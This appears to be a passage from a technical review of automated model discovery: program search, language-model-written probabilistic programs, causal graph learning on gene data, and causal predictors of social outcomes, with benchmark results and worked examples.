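
Even the right edit can fail if its parameter values are poor, such as the wrong length for a cycle. AutoGP therefore draws several sets of parameters for each edit and favors those that fit the data. In one example, five sets were enough for it to accept the right edit almost every time.

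The result is a weighted collection of programs, and the forecast averages over them. In an example from Saad and colleagues, most of the weight is first on a linear trend, then split between a cycle of constant size and one that grows with the trend, and finally on the growing cycle. A user can also find the probability that a series has any cycle by adding up the weights of the programs that contain Periodic.

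### Forecasts against neural networks

Saad and colleagues tested AutoGP against nine other methods on 1,428 monthly economic series from M3, a standard forecasting benchmark. AutoGP had the lowest average error over forecasts of 1 to 18 months. They reported improvements of more than 14 percent for single-number forecasts and more than 6 percent for 95 percent intervals. AutoGP took 35 seconds per series, compared with 37 for an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, and 415 for a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a newer one. AutoARIMA, a standard statistical method, took 13 seconds.

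The scores overstate the accuracy of every method that involves chance, because each is the lowest error from ten random runs, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which run would do best. Saad and colleagues also cite a study in which combinations of neural networks did about as well on M3 as combinations of statistical methods. Tuning the four types of network in that study took about 7,300 hours in total.

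The test also predates the widespread use of time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones. Pretraining should help most when a series is short, as these are, so AutoGP's lead over the networks of 2023 is weak evidence about how it compares with today's networks.

AutoGP is slow on long series. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. For series of more than 10,000 observations, Saad and colleagues suggest approximations, which are somewhat less accurate. Better search has already saved much time. A 2019 system by Saad and others searched for the same kind of kernels by editing one program at a time, and on some series it took 10 to 100 times as long as AutoGP to forecast equally well.

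### Language models that write the programs

General probabilistic languages can express mechanisms that a kernel grammar cannot, such as how an animal grows or how an enzyme works. But they allow far too many programs for random edits to find a good one, so researchers now have language models propose programs. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) used open models with seven or eight billion weights to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming.

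The language model writes the priors for the unknown quantities and then the likelihood, which connects them to the data. RefineStat checks each statement as it appears. If a statement contains an error, for example if it uses a distribution that PyMC lacks or uses `sd` where PyMC requires `sigma`, the language model has to rewrite it. PyMC then draws samples from the finished program's posterior, and RefineStat runs seven checks on whether the sampling worked. If the program passes fewer than five, the language model writes a new likelihood or, after repeated failures, a new prior. Among the programs that pass, RefineStat keeps the one estimated to predict left-out observations best.

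About half of the programs ran with these checks, compared with about a tenth without them. Kanda and colleagues then compared the best programs with ones written by experts, by OpenAI's o3 model, and by BoxLM, an earlier system in which one copy of GPT-4 proposes programs and another criticizes them. The table gives the sum of the log-probabilities of the left-out observations in each data set, so higher is better. The RefineStat column is for a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights.

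| Data | Expert | RefineStat | BoxLM | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 |
| Lengths of 27 dugongs | 22.4 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine falcon numbers | −112.6 | −114.3 | −173.1 | −133.3 |
| Infant heart surgery | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | – | −35.0 |

The expert's program for the dugong data scored 14 nats higher over 27 animals, so it made each length about 1.7 times as probable, on average, as the weaker program did. Kanda and colleagues nevertheless describe the dugong result as slightly lower than the others. The weaker program had passed all seven checks, which test the calculation and can't reveal a poor theory of how dugongs grow. RefineStat leaves out the usual test of the theory, which is to simulate data from the program and compare them with the real data, because that comparison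 often takes human judgment.

The study did not include a neural predictor, so it compares these programs only with other programs. The data sets are also small and well known, and a language model's training data may include analyses of them. Kanda and colleagues reworded the prompts for one model and got similar results, which is some evidence against memorization.

### Choosing experiments and revising theories

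*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that tests its theories against new data and chooses which data to collect. In the chemistry test, the system had to find a formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction based on seven quantities it could control, such as temperature, acidity and the concentration of an inhibitor. It began with three measurements, nine textbook formulas and up to twelve more from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model.

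Numerical software fits the constants in each formula and weights the formulas by an approximate marginal likelihood. The agent then looks for the experiment for which the leading formulas' predictions differ most, runs it, and compares the result with its own prediction. If the error is too large, the language model receives the data and proposes up to six more formulas, which can be small changes to existing ones. The agent scores them, discards the weakest, and chooses the next experiment, for at most 22 in total. The language model only proposes formulas, and the software calculates every probability and forecast.

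On simulated reactions, the agent needed fewer experiments than LLM-AutoSciLab, a rival that combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas. It also did better than GPT-5.6 Luna did when Luna predicted the outcomes directly from the data. The comparison covers the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which Murphy could score LLM-AutoSciLab at every stage.

For one reaction with an inhibitor, the rival's formula after 15 experiments contained temperature to the power of 25.8 and a constant of 1.49 × 10⁻⁶⁹ to offset its size. Its error was 0.75, far above the pass mark of 0.05. The agent found the true formula multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and passed with an error of 0.033. A person can read either formula, but the rival's would teach a chemist little about how the inhibitor works. On another reaction, the rival passed and the agent failed because its formula levels off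 at high concentrations, where the true rate keeps rising.

Murphy also tested the agent on systems with hidden parts. One was a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, each described by 13 quantities that the agent could not see. After two starting episodes, the agent chose four more combinations of meals and insulin, then predicted the patient's blood glucose under twelve new combinations. It was more accurate than GPT-5.6 Luna and two standard methods for fitting equations to time series. One of its programs explained the readings with six hidden quantities, including a memory of past insulin and a delay in the glucose sensor, which a reader can see in the code.

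In the third test, the agent sent pulses of current into simulated neurons whose ion channels open and close at random. Programs that included this randomness predicted the neurons' behavior much better than programs that treated it as measurement error. For one neuron, the normalized errors were 0.38 and 7.41, respectively.

All three tests favor explicit formulas. The data came from simulators that people had written as equations. Because 6 to 25 experiments are very few for training a neural network, the only neural predictor in the comparison was a language model answering from its prompt. Murphy also points out that the methods used different kinds and amounts of computation. The results are good evidence that programs can learn from few experiments when a compact mechanism exists, but they don't show which approach would do better with a million observations.

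### Games as a product of small programs

Video games provide far more data, and their rules are harder to fit into one formula. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models two Atari games with hundreds of short Python programs written by a language model, each describing one regularity. One program might set the player's horizontal speed to −2 after a move to the left, and another might make the player die on touching a skull.

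PoE-World turns each program's output into a probability distribution by putting most of the probability on the predicted value and a little on the others. It then raises each distribution to the power of a fitted weight and multiplies them together:

p(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ × p₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

Suppose the player moves left into a wall, and the possible speeds are −2, 0 and 2. The movement program gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and has a weight of 1. A wall program gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and has a weight of 2. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results for each speed gives 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. These rescale to 11, 88 and 1 percent, so the player probably stops. Away from walls, the wall program gives every speed the same probability, so it has no effect.

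PoE-World starts from a demonstration of less than a minute. The language model writes programs for short stretches of play. PoE-World then fits all the programs' weights together and deletes programs whose weights are close to zero. It repeats these steps as it plays and collects more data. A separate planner uses the predictions to choose moves.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network to play by trial and error, and with ReAct, in which a language model chooses the moves directly. They also tested WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a single program for the whole game. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player scores 100 for reaching the first key. The altered games rearrange familiar objects, as in a version of Pong with three balls.

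| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World, up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, up to 3,000 steps | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

With little experience, the programs did best in all four games. But PoE-World lost badly at Pong, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. The planner was also less reliable than its *Montezuma* scores suggest. In a separate test, it succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts at the original game and 4 of 9 at the altered one.

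The experiment compared PoE-World's prediction accuracy only with WorldCoder's, so it doesn't show whether a neural network trained to predict the next frame would have done better. In random frames from *Montezuma*, PoE-World predicted 76 percent of the attributes of moving objects correctly and got the whole next scene right 31 percent of the time. Adding rules that exclude physically impossible scenes barely changed the accuracy for whole scenes but raised the planner's successes from 2 in 9 to 5 in 9, so average accuracy missed a difference that mattered a great deal for acting on the predictions.

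The programs take lists of objects as input, but the software that extracts objects from the screen was unreliable, so the researchers had to repair it by hand for each game. They considered this infeasible for the full set of Atari games.

### Invented laws of physics

In the games, a demonstration showed the main objects and how they behave. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides no such demonstration. Its 22 simulated worlds have unfamiliar physics, such as forces that reverse from time to time or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. A language model places test particles, receives noisy records of their motion, and can have software fit the constants of any law it proposes. At the end, it submits an explanation in words and a Python function that predicts motion.

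To pass a world, the function's normalized error must be below 0.1, and another language model must score the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 against an expert's rubric. Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 percent of the worlds with one attempt at each and half with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent with one attempt and 36 percent with five. The best open model, Qwen3.5, passed fewer than 10 percent even with five attempts. The researchers used default settings for the two leading models and expect that more reasoning effort could raise their scores.

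The two leading models failed mainly on worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter, several species of particle or an extra dimension. In one failure, the model measured at too few different times to notice that the force was changing. The researchers attribute most failures to the models running too few informative experiments.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of all the models, but its explanations scored no higher than Claude's. After four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it chooses a law early and then adjusts the constants. A flexible formula can fit the effects of a hidden factor without representing it, much as the rival's chemistry formula used a huge power of temperature. Such a program could predict well in familiar conditions but fail in new ones, and it would mislead a reader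 about how the world works.

### What limits the search

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the program. With three base kernels and three ways to combine them, there are 27 kernels with two parts, 486 with three and 275,562 with five, if different orderings count separately. The same growth occurs in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where programs are built from operations that a neural network invents. These operations are codes with no preset meaning, so even a short program is hard to read.

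PoE-World reduces the number of candidates by searching for each regularity separately. If a game had 100 rules and ten candidate programs for each, a search over complete games would cover 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, while separate searches would cover 1,000 programs. To do this, PoE-World has to assume that the attributes of objects are independent of one another once the history is known. Its model of *Montezuma* is more than 4,000 lines long. A person can check any one rule, but the prediction depends on how all the weighted rules combine.

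Language models shorten the search by proposing plausible programs first, but nobody can be sure that the right one is among them. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, call this a bottleneck in their own system. In Murphy's agent, the candidates' weights add up to one, which leaves no weight for theories the language model hasn't proposed. If every candidate is wrong, the least bad can still receive nearly all the weight. Murphy's check on prediction errors guards against this only when the errors show up in experiments already done. Bengio's worry about missing theories therefore applies here too.

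Each candidate also needs a score. Wahl and colleagues list repeated simulation and likelihood estimation among the main limitations of their system. Murphy avoided most of this computation for the chemistry formulas by scoring each one on its best fit minus a penalty for each fitted constant. This is fast but only approximates the marginal likelihood. With the full calculation, however, a language model that has seen the data can inflate a theory's score by choosing narrow ranges for its constants.

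Hidden variables make scoring take much more computation, because the computer must average over all the values they might have taken. In the neuron comparison, the most thorough method tried 128 settings of the constants and simulated 128 possible histories of the ion channels for each. Scoring one theory once therefore took 16,384 simulated histories per experiment, or about 164,000 for ten experiments. Murphy found that the quick-to-compute penalty worked well here too as a replacement for the average over constants, provided the programs still simulated the random channels and averaged over their possible histories.

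PoE-World avoids hidden variables by giving every program the full history of the game as input. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this design because adding a shared hidden variable could mean rewriting every existing program. But a history of visible objects can't always replace a hidden variable. In a world with invisible matter, someone or something must first propose that the matter exists, and a bad fit alone doesn't show whether to change the force law or add a particle.

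## Causal graphs learned from data: gene networks and social outcomes

A causal graph contains less detail than a program because it doesn't specify the formula behind each arrow. Statisticians' general methods for learning these graphs from data can work well in clean simulations, but on real gene data they have done little better than crude rules. In social data, predictors that use only the causes of an outcome have been less accurate than those that use every available variable, even when applied to new groups of people.

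### Finding a graph with independence tests

Suppose gene A tends to switch on gene B, and gene B tends to switch on gene C. A is on in half of all cells, B matches A in 90 percent of cells, and C matches B in 80 percent. A researcher can see which genes are on in each cell but doesn't know how the genes are connected.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by connecting every pair of genes, then tests whether it can remove any connections. At first it can't, because all three pairs are related. For example, C is on in 74 percent of the cells where A is on, but only 26 percent of the cells where A is off.

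The algorithm next tests each pair while holding the third gene fixed. Among cells where B is on, C is on 80 percent of the time whether A is on or off. A gives no further information about C once the state of B is known, so the algorithm removes the connection between A and C. The other two connections pass the test and stay.

The algorithm still has to find the directions of the arrows. It can rule out the graph in which A and C are separate causes of B, because separate causes would be unrelated across all cells, and A and C are related. Three graphs remain: A → B → C, C → B → A, and a graph in which B affects both A and C. Each can produce the same percentages, so measuring more cells would not distinguish them. Graphs that can't be distinguished by observation alone form a Markov equivalence class, and PC returns a class instead of a single graph. The 25 possible graphs of three variables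 fall into 11 such classes.

An experiment can separate the three graphs. Suppose the researcher switches off B with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The graphs now make different predictions:

| Graph | Cells with A on | Cells with C on |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 50% | 20% |
| C → B → A | 10% | 50% |
| A ← B → C | 10% | 20% |

The choice of experiment matters. Switching off A would confirm or refute the first graph but could not distinguish the other two, which both predict that B and C would stay the same. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) automated this choice with the system that Murphy's agent competed against on enzyme reactions. Like that agent, the system runs the experiment on which its candidate theories disagree most. It recovered the exact graph for 14 of 45 simulated gene networks (31.1 percent), which was better than earlier methods. The simulated experiments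 had no measurement noise.

### Searching by score

The PC algorithm also assumes that no unmeasured gene affects two of the measured ones, and a mistake in an early test can lead to more mistakes in later ones. An alternative is to score whole graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. Scoring every graph is easy for three variables, which have 25 possible graphs, but five variables have 29,281 and ten have about 4 × 10¹⁸.

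Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, avoids trying every graph by changing one connection at a time. With 1,000 cells from the example, connecting A and B raises the log-probability of the data by about 368 nats, and connecting B and C adds about 193. A common way to score a graph is to subtract from this log-probability half the logarithm of the number of observations for each extra number in the theory. That penalty is about 3.5 nats here, so both connections greatly improve the score. An arrow from A to C would need two extra numbers, a penalty of 7 nats, and would typically gain only about 1 nat by chance, so GES leaves it out. It then checks whether removing any connection would improve the score. The three graphs in the class all have the same score, so GES can't distinguish between them either.

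NOTEARS, a method from 2018, replaces this step-by-step search with continuous optimization, the kind that trains neural networks. It stores the strength of every possible arrow in a table W, with a row and a column for each of the d variables and a zero wherever there is no arrow. It then looks for the strengths that best fit the data while satisfying one condition:

tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

W ∘ W, which I'll call M, is the table W with every entry squared, so that positive and negative effects can't cancel out. The matrix exponential exp(M) is the sum I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 and so on, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. M² has a positive entry on its diagonal exactly when some route of two arrows returns to its starting point, and the same is true of M³ for routes of three arrows. I adds d to the trace, and the condition subtracts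 it, so the result is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles.

If two variables each affect the other with a strength of 1, the left side of the condition is about 1.09. Reducing one strength to 0.1 lowers the value to about 0.01, and removing that arrow makes it zero. Because the value changes smoothly, an optimizer can reduce it step by step until the graph has no cycles.

### Keeping several graphs

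NOTEARS returns a single graph even when others fit equally well. DAG-GFlowNet, which Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others introduced in 2022, draws a sample of graphs from the posterior. It builds each graph by starting with no arrows and adding them one at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns probabilities to stopping and to adding each arrow that wouldn't complete a cycle. Training adjusts the network so that the chance of stopping at a graph is proportional to the graph's prior times its marginal likelihood.

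With two variables, suppose this product is 1 for the graph with no arrow and 4 for each graph with one arrow. A perfectly trained network would stop immediately with probability 1/9 and add each of the two possible arrows with probability 4/9. In larger graphs, the same graph can be reached by adding its arrows in different orders, and the training objective corrects for this. The network learns from the graphs it visits and generalizes to others, so it never has to list every possible graph.

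The main tests used simulated graphs with 5 and 20 variables, along with measurements of 11 proteins. For the 5-variable graphs, the researchers could calculate the exact posterior. Gene networks are much larger. Even with a known causal order, there are more than 10⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to draw the arrows between 622 genes.

### Simulations that give away the answer

Researchers have usually tested these methods on simulated data because they know the true graph behind it. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald warned in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that the scale of the variables in such data often reveals their causal order. Suppose A has a variance of 1, B equals A plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and C equals B plus independent noise with the same variance. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance puts them in causal order.

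The researchers turned this into a deliberately simple method called sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance, then uses linear regression to predict each one from those before it. It was competitive with NOTEARS on common simulated benchmarks. Both methods did much worse when the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, which changes the units but not the causal relationships. Good results on unscaled simulations are therefore weak evidence that a method can find causes in real data, where the units are often arbitrary.

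### CausalBench

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) instead used real data from about 325,000 human cells. Half came from K562, a leukemia cell line, and half from RPE1, a retinal cell line. In most cells, CRISPR had reduced the activity of a single gene, one of 622 in K562 and 383 in RPE1. About 22,000 cells were unperturbed controls. The researchers measured gene activity in every cell and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

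Nobody knows the true gene network, so Chevalley and colleagues evaluated each method's graph in two other ways. First, they compared its connections with those in biological databases, measuring precision (the share of the method's connections that the databases contain) and recall (the share of the databases' connections that the method found). Second, they checked the graph against the held-out experiments. For every arrow from one gene to another, they measured how far the second gene's activity shifted when CRISPR turned down the first. They also sampled pairs of genes with no path between them in the graph and counted how often turning down one had a significant effect on the other.

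The table gives results for K562. A higher average shift and a lower share of missed effects are better. GIES is a version of GES that uses the perturbation experiments, and DCDI-G uses them to train neural networks. For each gene, GRNBoost ranks the other genes by how well they predict it, without any theory of causation.

| Method | Uses perturbations | Precision | Recall | Average shift | Missed effects |
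|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | no | 22% | 68% | 0.133 | 12.6% |
| NOTEARS, neural version | no | 29% | 65% | 0.139 | 17.9% |
| Sortnregress | no | 63% | 7% | 0.171 | 18.4% |
| GES | no | 59% | 1% | 0.164 | 18.5% |
| PC | no | 46% | 2% | 0.152 | 18.7% |
| GIES | yes | 52% | 2% | 0.155 | 18.3% |
| DCDI-G | yes | 44% | 2% | 0.183 | 18.2% |
| Random connections | no | 26% | 1% | – | – |

GRNBoost found most of the known connections, but it was no more precise than random guessing, which suggests that it connected most of the genes to one another. Among the other methods, those with reasonable precision found almost none of the known connections. Sortnregress, the method meant as a warning, did better than PC and GES on most of these measures.

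GIES did slightly worse than GES on precision and average shift, even though the perturbation experiments should have helped it, as they do in the three-gene example. DCDI-G found strong effects but missed many others. When Chevalley and colleagues used all of the experiments instead of a quarter of them, no method improved by 10 percent or more on both cell lines.

Part of the problem is that PC, GES and GIES took too much computation to run on more than about 30 genes at a time, so the researchers divided the genes into groups and combined the results. A gene outside a group can then affect two genes inside it, which breaks the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Real gene networks also contain feedback loops, in which a gene affects itself through others, and most of these methods can't represent loops. This limitation comes from the format, because a graph without cycles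 can represent feedback only by giving each gene a separate variable for every point in time, and these experiments measured each cell once.

### What a simple average can find

*The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley et al., 2025) describes a contest whose winners significantly improved on the earlier results. One of the top methods, Mean Difference, simply calculates how much each gene's average activity changes when CRISPR turns down another gene, and draws an arrow wherever the change is large.

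In the three-gene example, switching off A lowers the share of cells with C on from 50 to 26 percent, so Mean Difference would draw an arrow from A to C. The arrow correctly predicts the effect on C of switching off A, but it would mislead a reader about the mechanism, since A has no effect on C in a cell where B is disabled. The held-out experiments in CausalBench would not reveal this mistake, because they can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones.

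Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, used simulations to find out why the causal methods fail on real data. Explicit causal methods did have an advantage under favorable conditions, with ten genes and no measurement noise. The best came close to the true graph. On a scale where 1 is perfect, DCDI scored 0.90 and AVICI, a neural network trained on many simulated networks, scored 0.92. Mean Difference scored 0.80 and GRNBoost2 0.53.

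They lost most of it when the simulations became more realistic. With 40 genes and realistic sequencing noise, Mean Difference was the best method. DCDI also needed several thousand cells to do well, and did not finish within 48 hours for networks of more than 50 genes. GIES did best with ten noisy genes, but its score was poor with 40 genes even without noise.

Sprengel and Velten then applied the methods to data from real melanoma cells in which CRISPR had targeted 248 genes, 221 of which passed the quality checks. Mean Difference usually scored highest, but the tests scored graphs on how well they matched measured effects, which Mean Difference calculates directly. The methods also produced very different graphs, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to interpret them. On 40 genes chosen for good data, the two most similar graphs, which came from two versions of the same method,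 shared 28 percent of their combined connections. On all 221 genes, no two graphs shared more than 4.8 percent.

A reader can catch some of the mistakes. GRNBoost2 and GIES reversed several arrows for STAT1, a well-studied gene involved in immune responses, so that genes STAT1 is known to control appeared as its causes. A biologist would notice this at once, but few genes are as well studied, and a reversed arrow for an unfamiliar gene would look as credible as a correct one.

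### Neural networks and simple rules

Predicting the effect of a perturbation doesn't require a graph. Several large neural networks, trained on data from millions of cells, do it directly. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven networks against one-line rules.

In one test, researchers used the networks to predict what happens when CRISPR turns up two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The researchers trained the networks on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half, repeating this with five random splits. The rival rule uses no data on pairs. It adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale, so if one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another quadruples it, the rule predicts an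 eightfold increase.

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The rule can't predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, so a flexible network should have an advantage there. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, but none of the networks predicted them better than a baseline that assumes nothing changes.

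Another test measured how well the networks predicted the effects of turning down genes that were never perturbed in their training data. None consistently did better than predicting the same average response whichever gene was turned down, or than a linear model that describes each gene and each perturbation by ten numbers. The linear model gave the best predictions of all when its descriptions of the perturbations were learned from experiments on another cell line. Training on perturbation experiments therefore helped more than training on vast numbers of unperturbed cells.

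The comparison seems fair to the networks. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code. When one network's developers suggested a correction that made its results worse, Ahlmann-Eltze's team kept the original version. But the team used only four datasets, all from cell lines. If the best of these networks set the standard for completeness, the additive rule would score above 100 percent even though it predicts none of the interactions.

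### The argument since 2025

Later studies disagree on whether the simple rules are really better. *Systema* extended the comparison to ten datasets and found that averages did about as well as three established networks. *Systema* and *Diversity by Design* (2025) both raise a problem with the scoring. Many perturbations have similar effects, so an average response can score well without distinguishing one perturbation from another. Such a prediction would not help a drug developer find the one gene with an unusual effect.

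Papers on some new networks report clear improvements over existing methods. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) describes a network that significantly outperformed leading methods in every setting tested. *PerturbDiff* (2026) presents another, which ranked first on nearly all of 12 measures on two very large datasets and second on a smaller one. The researchers note that simple methods can do well on one dataset and fail on the next.

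But linear models still win some comparisons. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), a linear model's predictions correlated at 0.515 with the observed changes, compared with 0.460 for the best deep network. The linear model also relied on a neural network, because it described each gene with numbers from a language model, and those numbers mean little to a reader.

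*The Delta Gap* (2026) also reports that a linear model outperformed every deep network tested. A method that copied the responses to the known perturbations that seemed most similar reached a correlation of 0.211. When the researchers gave it the true similarities, the correlation rose to 0.592. This suggests there is room for improvement, since much of the information needed was already in the training data but the method was poor at identifying which perturbations were similar.

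The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. The networks may even make it harder to find causal graphs. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran four graph-learning algorithms on predictions from four networks instead of laboratory data. The networks exaggerated the effects of perturbations, which made the recovered graphs worse.

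### Predicting people's outcomes from causes alone

Researchers who study health and employment records can't switch off a person's education as they could a gene, but they often know enough to name likely causes without an algorithm. Many of them expect predictors based on these causes to work better in new places, because a cause should have the same effect everywhere, while a correlation may not hold. Bengio and colleagues expect something similar of the Scientist AI.

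Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, income, unemployment, voting and hospital deaths. Each dataset covers several domains, such as different groups of people. They trained predictors on some domains and tested them both on new people from those domains and on people from a domain left out of training.

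They sorted the variables by reading the research on each subject. For diabetes, they classed four of the 25 variables as causes: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13 were arguably causes. Obesity, for instance, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Six were effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure, heart disease and having health insurance.

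Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, including decision trees and several kinds of neural network. In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every variable were the most accurate, within the margin of error, inside and outside the training domains. Predictors that used only the clear causes were the least accurate. In seven tasks, they did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

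In seven tasks, the predictor with every variable also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal predictor when moved to a new domain. The causal predictor lost less in only one task, hospital deaths, where it predicted the more common outcome for everyone and so had little accuracy to lose.

Automated causal methods didn't help. Some, such as invariant risk minimization, look for patterns that hold in every training domain. Nastl and Hardt could test these methods on eight tasks, and the methods did no better on any of them than ordinary predictors trained on the wider set of possible causes. The PC algorithm found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, but this is a result of unemployment.

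Since some of their classifications were probably wrong, the researchers also removed the causal variables one at a time and tried 500 random sets of variables for each task. The only exception was a task predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the variable for the skill being tested improved predictions on data from new schools. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the improvement from dropping it doesn't support causal predictors.

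### Why effects are useful evidence

An effect can be good evidence of its cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of people have diabetes, and that high blood pressure affects 60 percent of them and 30 percent of everyone else. A person with high blood pressure has an 18 percent chance of having diabetes, compared with 6 percent for a person without it. A predictor that ignores blood pressure because it doesn't cause diabetes loses this information.

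Non-causal variables can also stand in for unrecorded causes. A survey may not ask about diet or family history, but other answers may be related to them. The theory behind causal predictors assumes that the data include all the direct causes of the outcome, which is true of few surveys. In two of the hospital tasks, only 5 of 7,491 variables were clear causes.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a further explanation. If domains differ only in how common each combination of variable values is, the most accurate classifier for one domain is also the most accurate for the others. For example, a new region may have more older smokers, but their risk is the same as that of older smokers elsewhere. The best strategy is then to predict as accurately as possible using all the available variables.

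Causal effects may also transfer less well between settings than the theory assumes. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Social scientists are used to such differences. A causal arrow may depend on local conditions that the graph leaves out.

### When the causal model should win

In theory, a predictor based on an outcome's direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when all the other variables may change by any amount, provided that the data include every direct cause and the rule that produces the outcome stays the same. For smaller changes, another predictor can be better.

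A simplified example shows how large the change must be. Let X be a risk score based on a person's causes, Y the severity of the illness, and Z a blood pressure reading:

Y = X + noise
Z = Y + noise

Both noise terms have a variance of 1. Predicting Y from X alone gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both variables is (X + Z)/2, with an error of 0.5. If a new clinic's equipment reads too high by an amount s, the error of this second predictor rises to 0.5 + s²/4, while the error from X alone stays at 1. The causal predictor, X alone, is therefore better only if s is more than about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in their simulations, where the causal variables predicted better only after a strong shift.

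Such shifts do occur. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which causal methods seemed to help predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. Some tests on images also look promising. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce realistic datasets on which these methods win. Limited data may also matter, because the theory assumes unlimited samples. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), which cites their study, examines this issue.

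The study tested a stricter rule than the requirement to write a theory as a causal graph, since a graph can include an outcome's effects as well as its causes. In the example, the graph X → Y → Z gives the prediction (X + Z)/2, which matches the best unrestricted predictor, so the format does not reduce accuracy. The loss in the 16 tasks came from discarding variables.

The graph can also make repairs easier. A person who learns that the new equipment reads too high can subtract s in the rule for Z and leave the rule for Y alone, which brings the error back to 0.5 without any new data on patients' illnesses. This works only if the person knows which rule changed and the graph is right.

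None of the 16 tasks tested predictions about the effects of an action. If a patient takes a drug that lowers Z by 2, the predictor (X + Z)/2 lowers its estimate of the illness, Y, by 1, even though the drug has only treated a symptom. The causal graph gives the right answer because setting Z removes the arrow from Y to Z, so the estimate of Y depends only on X. A guardrail that has to judge the effects of actions must get cases like this right, and accuracy on passively recorded data doesn't measure whether it can.

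## Choices between gambles: what each added constraint costs

Nastl and Hardt's causal predictors lost accuracy because they ignored useful variables. A theory can also lose accuracy when it uses every variable but combines them in a fixed way. Choices between gambles are well suited to measuring this loss because researchers can start from a classic formula and relax its constraints one at a time until they reach an unrestricted neural network. On nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, the best-fitting form of prospect theory predicted the more popular gamble 82.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for the unrestricted network.

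### Thirteen thousand pairs of gambles

These pairs come from choices13k, a dataset that Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles, drawn at random from a large set generated by an algorithm. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities. Each worker chose five times from each of 20 pairs and, for 16 of them, learned after each choice what both gambles had paid. Workers earned 75 cents plus a tenth of their winnings on one randomly selected pair. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen in more than 80 percent of trials.

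A theory has to predict the share of choices that went to each gamble, and its score is the mean squared error of those predictions. The observed shares are imprecise because only about 16 people answered each problem. Suppose the true share is 70 percent. Even a perfect theory would have a mean squared error of about 0.013 if each person made the same choice all five times, or about 0.003 if all 80 choices were independent. Its actual error would probably fall between the two.

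### One choice under three theories

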